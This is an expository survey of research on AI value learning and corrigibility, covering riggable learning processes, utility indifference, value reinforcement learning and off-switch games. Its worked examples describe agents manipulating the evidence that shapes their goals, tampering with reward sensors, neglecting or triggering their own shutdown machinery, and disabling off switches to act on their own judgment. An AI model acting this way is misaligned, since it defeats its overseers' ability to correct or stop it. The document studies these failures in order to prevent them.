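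If the mother says "banker", the top two environments remain and are equally likely. Averaging their utility functions gives $U_B$, as the original process requires. The rule works because deterministic environments usually outnumber histories, which leaves plenty of freedom to choose utility functions that average correctly.

But nobody would have chosen these functions. Two of them contain a negative amount of a career, and neither belongs to the child's original pool of candidates. The theorem also guarantees that the new agent behaves as the old one did, so the uninfluenceable equivalent of the chess agent would make the same swap and play to lose. Theorem 4 therefore gives a designer little reassurance about a process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. It does show that no test of behaviour could distinguish the two properties if the tester were free to invent both the environments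 and the utility functions.

### Paying to steer

Riggable processes have another fault. Suppose now that asking the mother lowers the child's utility by 1 under either utility function, perhaps because she lives further away. The child knows that she will say "banker" and that its father will say "doctor".

| | Score under $U_B$ | Score under $U_D$ | Utility function the child ends up with | Child's own score |
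|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $U_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $U_D$ | 1 |

The child asks its mother and scores 9, although asking the father would have been better by 1 whichever career is right. With these numbers, the child would accept any penalty below 9 to get a convenient goal.

Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" to another if, from some point on, every utility function in the pool scores all of the first policy's possible results below all of the second's. An agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it follows its best policy (Proposition 6). The guarantee is modest, since the chess agent satisfies it. Swapping the functions is worse if the agent should win but better if it should lose, so the swap is not worse by every function.

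Not every riggable process leads to a visible sacrifice. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses no reward under either function by asking the mother. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if someone could replace its utility functions so that the agent's best policy would sacrifice reward with certainty. The replacement has to preserve mixtures, so a half-and-half mix of two old functions becomes a half-and-half mix of their replacements. The rest of the learning process stays the same.

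The proof shows how to choose the replacements. For the child, they could be these:

| | Replacement for $U_B$ | Replacement for $U_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 |
| Ask the father | 2 | 0 |

Under both replacements, asking the father scores 1 higher than asking the mother. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it expects 1 from asking her and 0 from asking him, so it asks her anyway. If it thinks all four combinations are equally likely, it expects an average of 0 from asking its mother and 1 from asking its father, so it sensibly asks its father.

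### Reading the conditions off a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues study the same problem with causal influence diagrams. They divide each observation into a state, which the utility function scores, and data, which the agent uses to learn about the utility function. The user's true utility function has its own node in their diagrams, which to the agent is part of the unknown environment. Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, matches their approach to his own. When the learning process is uninfluenceable, his pair of environment and $\eta$ plays the same role as their pair of environment and true utility function, although the individual parts do not correspond one to one.

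In the diagram of an uninfluenceable process, no directed path leads from the agent's policy to the node for its utility function. If the designer can justify a diagram without such a path, no calculation is needed. But the diagram of the child's learning process has the same path for all three priors, from the choice of parent to the answer to the career. A path shows only that influence is possible, so an auditor who finds one needs the probabilities to know whether the agent can use it.

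The two groups also use the word "uninfluenceable" differently. Everitt and colleagues, who credit the term to Armstrong and colleagues, use it for a learning process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues call that property "unriggability" and define "uninfluenceable" more strictly. Both learning designs that Everitt and colleagues recommend also meet the stricter definition.

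Carey suggested another way to see the distinction, in a comment on Armstrong's comparison. Researchers who study cause and effect separate the effect of a treatment on one individual from its average effect over a group. A drug that cures half its patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, though it affects everyone who takes it. Carey guessed that uninfluenceability is like requiring the agent's decision to have no individual effect on its utility function, while unriggability is like requiring no average effect. (His comment says "riggability" for the second, but the sense requires the opposite.)

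In the parent example, the treatment is to ask the father instead of the mother, and each environment is one patient.

| Mother's answer, father's answer | Weight of $U_B$ after asking the mother | Weight of $U_B$ after asking the father | Effect of switching to the father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker, banker | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Banker, doctor | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Doctor, banker | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Doctor, doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

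If the child knows that its parents agree, only the top and bottom rows are possible, and switching has no effect in either. If all four rows are equally likely, the two non-zero effects cancel. If the child knows that the second row applies, the average effect is −1 and the process is riggable.

An action can change what an agent believes about its utility function even when the learning process is uninfluenceable, which requires only that the action not affect which utility function is right. When the drone sends its customer a plain message, the reply changes the drone's weights, as it should if the drone is learning. In a world where the customer is at home, the weight of $U_{home}$ rises from 0.5 to an average of 0.82. The difference between changing the agent's beliefs and changing which utility function is right is hard to see in the parent example, because each parent's answer settles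 the question completely.

### A test procedure

An auditor needs access to the learning process itself, because the agent's behaviour and its composite score, $\sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U \mid h)$, are not enough. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the composite score whether the learning process is riggable. For example, a child with a fixed goal that gave 10 points for hearing "banker" from its mother would behave exactly like the child that rigs its career.

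1. **List the ways the agent could obtain evidence.** Armstrong's suggestions include choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, using ambiguous words or leading questions, bribing or threatening people, and taking over the channel that carries their answers. An agent could also exploit the way it generalizes from examples. People tend to judge pulling a lever to divert a train towards one person differently from pushing someone in front of it, though the cases are formally alike, so the agent could present whichever gets the reply it wants. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm with a reason to tell a user the secret password while supposedly asking for it, because its reward depended indirectly on a correct entry.

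2. **Model how each source would respond.** For every method on the list, the auditor estimates what the principal would say in each possible environment. These estimates should come from real replies where possible. If the auditor borrows the likelihoods inside $P_2$, the test will miss any mismatch between $P_1$ and $P_2$. For the drone, those likelihoods would make the ticked form look as balanced as the plain message.

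3. **Compare the expected weights.** The auditor computes the expected final weight of each candidate under each policy, and looks for differences. For the drone, the weights of 0.8 and 0.5 for $U_{home}$ reveal the problem at once. The comparison has to be repeated from later points in the history, especially after the agent has had a chance to discover what people would say. An agent can pass at the start and fail after listening at the door.

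4. **Repeat the comparison given particular facts.** The facts should be ones that the agent cannot affect, such as which task is easy or which side it plays. To detect the chess swap, the auditor has to compare the weights separately for heads and tails. Here too, ordinary learning can produce a difference, because a policy that gathers more evidence will bring the weights closer to the truth. A reversal is a warning sign, as is a difference between two policies that both settle the question.

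5. **Look for a rule $\eta$.** The auditor treats the probability of each candidate in each environment as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with the numbers for each environment adding up to 1. The definition of an uninfluenceable process then becomes a set of linear equations, which a standard solver can handle for a small model. If the equations have no solution, as in the parent example with four equally likely combinations, the agent can influence the process. The candidates must be the designer's own, or Theorem 4 will supply artificial ones that always fit.

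6. **Substitute test utility functions.** If the auditor can replace the candidates while leaving the rest of the learning process alone, Theorem 7 suggests an experiment. The auditor picks two actions that lead to different expected weights and writes utility functions that all favour one of them by the same amount, as in the child's replacement table. An agent that still picks the other action is paying to steer. This test can confirm what the comparison of weights found, but it will not detect the chess swap, because the swap is unriggable.

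A solution for $\eta$ is also worth reading carefully, because it specifies which facts determine the agent's values. A drone that flew to the home for every even order number and to the office for every odd one would pass all six tests. Its learning process is uninfluenceable but has nothing to do with what customers want. The tests also do not measure how the agent treats people while it gathers evidence, so a drone that pesters its customer with honest questions would pass too.

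When a test fails, the auditor can calculate how strong the agent's incentive is. The drone would give up about 0.10 in expected utility to use the ticked form instead of the plain message, and the child would give up as much as 9 to ask its mother. A small incentive may still matter if the agent loses little by acting on it, and it can grow as the agent learns to predict people better. For a complex system, the lists of methods and environments will always be incomplete, so a pass applies only to those the auditor included.

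People are most likely to want a learning process they can modify while it runs, but Armstrong and colleagues expect that such a process will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some processes could be "almost unriggable" and also easier to specify and change.

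## Changing a design that lets the agent steer its learning

When a learning process fails these tests, its designer can redefine what the agent is trying to learn, compensate the agent for changes to its values, or forbid actions that would bias its evidence. Each repair removes a reason for the agent to steer its learning, but also makes the designer give up something, such as the chance to correct the agent while it runs.

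### What the principal would have said

Counterfactual learning has the agent maximize the utility function that its principal would have named if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. If the agent has to maximize the utility function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because nothing it does can change what the envelope contained. If it has to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can insert a utility function that is easy to maximize. In a third version, it has to maximize what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still slip in a note, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

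To apply this to any learning process $P_2$, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi$ and defines

$$P(U \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P_2(U \mid h)$$

For each possible environment $\mu$, the formula applies the old learning process to the histories that the default policy would have produced there. The result depends only on the environment, so it can serve as the rule $\eta$ that an uninfluenceable process requires. The agent can act differently from the default policy, and it uses its observations to infer which environment it is in.

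The sandwich drone preferred to send a form with "home" already ticked because the form raised the expected weight of $U_{home}$ to 0.8. Suppose its default policy is to send the plain message. If it sends the form anyway and gets "home" back, the customer has a 4 in 7 chance of being at home and about a 56% chance of having replied "home" to a plain message, assuming mistakes on the form and the message are unrelated. The old learning process then gives $U_{home}$ a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.9. If the form comes back marked "work", the weight is 0.18. The expected weight is 0.5, the same as with a plain message. The drone now scores the form at 0.49 and the plain message at 0.675, so it sends the plain message.

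The designer has to choose a default policy that asks the question well. If the default were to send the ticked form, the drone could no longer steer its learning but would still be biased towards home deliveries.

### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested counterfactual learning on the example of the child who asks a parent which career to choose. Their grid is four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square west and its mother two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 under the banker's utility function $U_B$, is directly north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's function $U_D$, is directly south. Each move lowers the agent's score by 0.1 under both functions, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope.

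The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives each function a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to its mother, so for this agent the right career is the one she would name. Armstrong and colleagues also treated her answer as correct when they scored both agents. They trained each agent by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setup.

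| What the agents know about the parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

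In the first setup, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent knows what its mother will say, but its weights change only when it hears her, so it spends four extra moves going to her. When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them, keeps its half-and-half weights, and takes the money, which is worthless to a doctor. In the third setup, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer, and half the time his answer differs from the mother's. The learning process in that setup is unriggable, so the expected weights do not reveal the loss.

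The agent has only 36 states, one for each combination of 12 squares and three sets of weights, so anyone can work out the best routes by hand. The experiment mostly confirms that calculation by showing that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the same routes.

The scoring also favours the counterfactual agent. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would score 5.2 in the third setup and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The second setup is better evidence because both parents give the same answer, so the standard agent is wrong whichever parent is right. But in every setup the experimenters gave the agents accurate beliefs about how the parents might answer. Outside a grid, an agent would have to estimate how people would have answered a question it never asked, and the experiment doesn't test whether it could.

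### Keeping people in control

Counterfactual learning takes control away from the people who are present. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show this with a robot at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward of 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Half the people who arrive are under age, and two in three look like they belong to their true age group. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. A human checks one person in a hundred, corrects any wrong decision about a wristband, and fines the robot 1 for each mistake. The robot expects about 0.5 per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

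The counterfactual repair replaces "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification", which amounts to being an adult. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The default policy would score badly, with an expected −1 per person, but the robot never has to follow it. The drawback is that real wristbands now matter only as evidence of age. If a manager took away a drunk adult's wristband, the robot would still gain by serving that person.

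Armstrong and O'Rourke offer an alternative called the causal counterfactual. The robot at the bar is now scored only on people the human has checked, earning 1 for serving an adult and losing 1 for serving a minor. It cannot influence anyone's age or whom the human checks. Unless it receives a fine, it also cannot tell whether a check took place, so it treats everyone as possibly checked. In this design, the human's real decisions affect the robot's utility. The designer has to find events that, like these checks, the agent can neither influence nor rule out.

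All these calculations have to use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. If the designer used a different model, the agent could exploit the mismatch, as the drone exploited the difference between its predictions and its learning process.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic repair. It calculates how far each action would move the expected mix of utility functions from its value under the default policy, then shifts the resulting functions back by that amount. Suppose that by default the child settles on banking without asking anyone, but can instead ask an aunt who is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Asking her would move the expected mix from $U_B$ to an even blend, so the repair adds $\tfrac12 U_B - \tfrac12 U_D$ to whatever the child learns. If the aunt says "doctor", the child ends up with the even blend. If she says "banker",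 the child ends up with $\tfrac32 U_B - \tfrac12 U_D$ and actively dislikes medicine. The repair makes a process unriggable but not uninfluenceable, so the chess agent could still swap its utility functions and play to lose.

### Paying the agent for a change of values

People sometimes need to replace an agent's values outright. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could respond by seizing the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed preventing this by making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

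The Arbital article *Utility indifference* describes a switch between two utility functions as the most basic form of value learning from observation. The agent should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to cause people to use it or prevent them from using it.

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong explains why he did not simply make the agent believe that nobody would ever press the button. That event is hard to define, and false beliefs in a very capable agent could have unpredictable effects. He changed the agent's utilities instead. Suppose an agent maximizes $u$ and receives a signal to adopt $v$. On its way, the signal passes through a random event that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. If it gets through, the agent's utility function becomes

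$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The first expectation is what the agent expects to achieve by $v$ once it has changed. The second is what it would have expected to achieve by $u$ if the random event had blocked the signal. Both are fixed numbers once the change has happened, so they have no effect on which later action is best, and the agent simply maximizes $v$.

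For example, suppose the cake agent currently counts only deaths and could cause three. Its programmers are about to make it count cakes instead, and it could bake one. After the change, its utility is the number of cakes it bakes, minus the 1 it could bake, plus the 3 deaths it could have caused. It scores 3 if it bakes the cake and 2 if it doesn't, so it bakes the cake. Before the change, it expects 3 whether or not the signal gets through, so it gains nothing by blocking the signal. If blocking used up resources it needed for one of the deaths, it would expect only 2. It also gains nothing by making its next goal easier, because if it arranged to be able to bake ten cakes, it would score 10 − 10 + 3, which is still 3.

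The compensation works even for a utility function that nobody fully understands, because calculating it requires only the function's expected values. These must be finite, so either the function or the amount of utility the agent can produce must be bounded. Armstrong notes that the agent is indifferent only to changes made through the approved process and would still resist others. He leaves open how to make the process arrive at good values.

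Before a change, the agent plans as though the change will never happen. Armstrong proves that it will put off a task it could do better later, even when it knows its values will have changed by then. Suppose the drone can deliver a sandwich now, with an expected utility of 0.6, or wait out a storm and deliver it with an expected utility of 0.9, but its operators will give it a different job before the storm ends. An indifferent drone waits and never delivers the sandwich, because it gets the new job first.

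### What indifference leaves unprotected

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a variation of this method in a paper that Armstrong co-wrote. Their agent has a shutdown button. If nobody presses it, the agent maximizes a normal utility function, $U_N$. If someone does, the agent maximizes $U_S$, which favours a safe shutdown, and receives compensation that makes the two cases equally good in expectation. For any first action $a$, its expected utility is then

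$$E[U \mid a] = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a]$$

$U_S$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the agent's first action takes no account of how well a shutdown would go.

Suppose the agent is writing software for a fleet of construction machines. Including code that stops the machines when someone presses the button would lower $U_N$ by 0.01. Leaving the code out would lower $U_S$ by 1,000 if someone pressed it. The agent leaves it out, because its compensation would rise enough to cover the loss. These figures are illustrative, but Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that the agent makes the same choice however small the gain in $U_N$ and however large the loss in $U_S$. It will not accept any loss in $U_N$ to preserve its own shutdown behaviour or to build that behaviour into its successors.

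The agent can also gain by pressing the button itself. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$ is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The agent gains from the arm because the compensation depends on its first action and not on how the coin lands. An agent that could not reach its button might commit to a destructive act after bad news, so that its programmers would press the button for it.

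Soares and colleagues think counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but they consider the problem of successors harder. They say Armstrong's original version avoids the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour, although it still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs. Armstrong is less confident. In his 2015 paper, he accepts that an indifferent agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, and might build subagents without it, though he suggests a small change to the method may help. His formula supports this concession, because it makes the agent plan as though every update will fail. Such an agent has no use for the machinery that carries out updates, and might dismantle it for parts. Indifference therefore does not meet Arbital's requirement that the agent want to keep the switch working.

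The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which an agent that shuts down receives the utility it would otherwise have expected once it reached the button. An agent that expects 5 at that point gets 5 for shutting down, so it will avoid the button if another route earns it 6. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

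Armstrong and O'Rourke apply a corrective reward to the concert robot when it moves from the door to the bar. The correction adds the best score the robot could still achieve under its old utility function and subtracts the score it expects under its new one. This cancels any gain at the bar from extra wristbands. The robot therefore gives wristbands at the door only to people who look old enough, and at the bar it serves whoever is wearing one.

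They acknowledge that the correction is unstable, because the agent could delete it without changing its expected reward. They suggest subtracting only a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of the new earnings, so that the agent keeps a small share, but that share restores some of the original incentive. With their numbers, giving a wristband to someone who looks under age costs the robot an extra 1/300 in expected fines and raises its expected earnings at the bar by 297/300. If $\epsilon$ is more than 1/297, or about 0.3%, the robot goes back to giving wristbands to everyone. A designer who did not know these figures would have trouble choosing a safe $\epsilon$.

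### Restricting the agent to consistent evidence

In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats its reward as evidence about the true utility function and avoids actions that would distort this evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, taking into account any tampering with the reward. $C(u)$ is its prior over utility functions, which implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the true utility of $s$ is $r$.

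An agent that treats reward as evidence, with no other change to its design, still behaves exactly like a reward maximizer. Once it has observed a reward of 1 in some state, the only candidate utility functions left are those that give that state a utility of 1, so its expected utility always equals the reward it sees.

The repair is to allow an action only if, in every state it might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

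Suppose a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and has two candidate utility functions, $u_1$ with a prior of 2/3 and $u_2$ with a prior of 1/3. Losing has a utility of −1 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$, and the neutral position has a utility of 0 under both. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to always report 1. It then becomes certain of $u_2$, so the plan is worth 1. The restriction forbids this plan, because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 while $C$ gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an unaltered sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

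The same comparison could stop the drone from using the ticked form. The drone predicts that seven in eight forms will come back marked "home", but its learning process implies that only half should. The plain message passes because both figures are one half. The 2016 paper says its method should extend from rewards to other kinds of evidence, such as these replies, but does not prove this.

Theorem 14 in that paper says that, for every allowed action, the agent's expected utility reduces to

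$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula the agent uses to evaluate actions, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it. The proof shows that allowed actions satisfy a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, which still lets the agent learn from the reward it receives.

The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- **The agent acts once and receives one reward.** The paper leaves longer interactions to future work, although a value learner normally needs many rounds of feedback.
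- **$B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensor is honest.** If the drone noticed that 60% of customers answer "home" to a plain message while its prior stayed at one half, even the plain message would fail the test.
- **At least one action passes.** The test covers every state an action might lead to, so a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the sensor can rule an action out. The paper asks whether the condition could hold on average instead.

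The conclusion that the agent learns the true utility function also assumes that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The theorem rules out only the incentive to distort evidence, so the agent can still have a reason to tamper if a candidate utility function assigns value to high sensor readings for their own sake.

A reversed sensor can pass the test too. Suppose the chess agent gives $u_1$ and $u_2$ equal weight, and a fault turns every −1 into 1 and every 1 into −1. In a lost position, the agent expects each reward half the time with or without the fault, so $B$ and $C$ still agree. But with the fault, it learns exactly the wrong utility function. The paper lists this reversal as allowed in its example, where the priors are 2/3 and 1/3, but by its definition those unequal priors should rule the reversal out in the lost position. The agent has no incentive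 to reverse its sensor, but the restriction doesn't reliably prevent the reversal.

The paper also reports an experiment with 20 states. Each state combines one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor, which could be honest, reversed, stuck at the minimum reward of −3, or stuck at the maximum of 3. The agent could move directly to any state. A reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out its prior over ten candidate utility functions from two states where the sensor was known to be honest, then chose among the allowed actions. Under most settings, it was allowed to enter only states with an honest sensor.

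The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. The experimenters built the agent's predictions from a correct model of how each sensor condition changes the reward. According to the paper, designers probably couldn't specify such a model in most real cases, and an agent that had one could probably maximize the undistorted reward directly. The restriction is meant for agents without such a model, but the experiment didn't test any agents of this kind.

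### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it removes | What it assumes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual learning | Any influence of the agent's actions on which utility function is right | A default policy that asks the right question, and an agent that can estimate the answer it would have produced | Little room for people to correct the agent while it runs |
| Causal counterfactual | The incentive to rig the event that determines the agent's goal | Related events that the agent can neither influence nor rule out | A goal that depends on finding suitable events, such as random checks |
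| Indifference | The incentive to block a planned change of values or to choose the next values | Finite expected utilities and, in Armstrong's version, a random event that can block the change | No reason to maintain the updating machinery or pass it on to successors, and in some versions a reason to trigger the change |
| Value reinforcement learning | The incentive to distort the reward as evidence | A single action, matching beliefs about reward and utility, and at least one allowed action | Candidates that value tampering for its own sake, reversed sensors that pass the test, and no proof for longer interactions |

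## Keeping the agent open to correction after it has learned

Utility indifference compensates an agent for being stopped. An agent that is unsure of its goal may accept being stopped without compensation, because a person reaching for the off switch is evidence about that goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reasoning holds. They built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot serves a utility function that only the human knows.

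### The off-switch game

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has utility $U$ for a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off.

A rational human approves whenever $U$ is at least 0, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. The best the robot can do alone is $\max(E[U],0)$. By deferring, it gains

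$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot's proposed action has utility $U$, which is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has expected utility 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a human who never errs has expected utility 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the robot in the bad case, which yields 0. The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on $U$. If the human approved at random half the time, waiting would have expected utility 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act.

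If the human gives the wrong verdict at a rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − $e$) − 0.4 × 10$e$ = 6 − 10$e$. The robot therefore stops deferring once the human errs more than 40% of the time. The error rate it tolerates falls as it becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that $U$ is +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate that ends deference |
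|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

If acting wrongly and stopping wrongly are equally bad, the robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by deferring, even to a faultless human.

People are more likely to err when little is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a noisily rational human. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

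$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random. The first term offsets this loss and is larger when the robot is less certain and the human's approval tracks $U$ more closely. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has a clear goal and a very unreliable supervisor, so it should not give the toddler an off switch.

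Later work relaxed these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from a signal, as a machine-learning system might. If the human is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not sufficient, since in the example above a robot that is only 60% sure still bypasses a human who errs half the time.

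Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that keeping the robot permanently unsure of what the human wants makes it less useful. A robot with no idea what the human wants cannot pick a sensible action to propose. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but lowered that value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

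### Listening without obeying

A small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to end deference. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If her answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth

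$$0.9(1-\epsilon) \times 45 - 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

So if $\epsilon$ is more than about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking. It might mishear Alice, and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

Such an assistant would still accept free information. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 2% and Alice says no. The assistant thinks there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. It expects that, if she did like it, she would like it far more than she could dislike it otherwise. Booking is therefore still worth about 2.8, so the assistant would listen to her and then book anyway. Neth argues that deferring differs from learning, because an agent that defers gives up the option of overruling the answer.

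The threshold in this example is low because the assistant thinks little is at stake. In the off-switch game, a robot that sees a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 10 stops deferring once the human errs 1% of the time. If the possible loss is 500, it keeps deferring until the human errs about a third of the time. High stakes therefore favour deference, but only if the agent recognizes them. Neth imagines an agent with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent is confident that people would not mind, it may go ahead without asking.

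Neth also questions whether artificial agents will always value information. I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases, or that lack precise probabilities, may refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also generally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow some chance that it will update wrongly. Any such chance makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

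Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior should not obey its principal when it has good reason to think the principal is mistaken. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences may be just as hard.

### When each side knows something the other does not

Even a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot could lack a fact the human has and so choose an action the human knows to be disastrous. But in their game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption and finds that a robot may do best to act without giving the human a chance to switch it off, even when the human is perfectly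 rational and shares its goal.

In one example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. The human knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Human sees | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
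| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best joint plan, which averages 1.75, the human follows the same rule, but the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The whole gain comes from running old code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused even though it is worth +3.

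At least one best plan has the assistant always defer to the human if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and at least one has it never defer if the assistant knows everything the human knows. Surprisingly, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit, but runs one type of code without asking if the human sees the whole number. The human can then approve the other type on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0, but only if a request to wait reveals which type it is. The average rises from 1 to 4/3.

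Letting the human and the assistant communicate can also reduce human control. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, always waiting is again one of the best plans. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. Both players benefit from the better coordination, so an auditor who looked only at average results would miss the loss of control. Garber and colleagues assume a single round, a rational human and free feedback, and leave open what happens without these assumptions.

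### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that an agent that is uncertain about values will defer only until it has learned enough. The LessWrong article *updated deference* describes this "problem of fully updated deference". An agent that is unsure of its goal may prefer being shut down to acting on a bad guess, because people will pursue what they really want once it is off. But it can often do better by learning what people want and pursuing that itself.

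For example, suppose the robot in the off-switch game has a second action, worth 10 in the case where the first is worth −10. It can learn which case holds by watching people for a month. If people switch it off, they do the job themselves, which is worth 5.

- Proposing the first action and accepting the verdict is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.
- Disabling the switch, watching for a month and then taking the right action is worth 10.

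The robot disables its off switch before it has learned anything, because it can already foresee what the information will be worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

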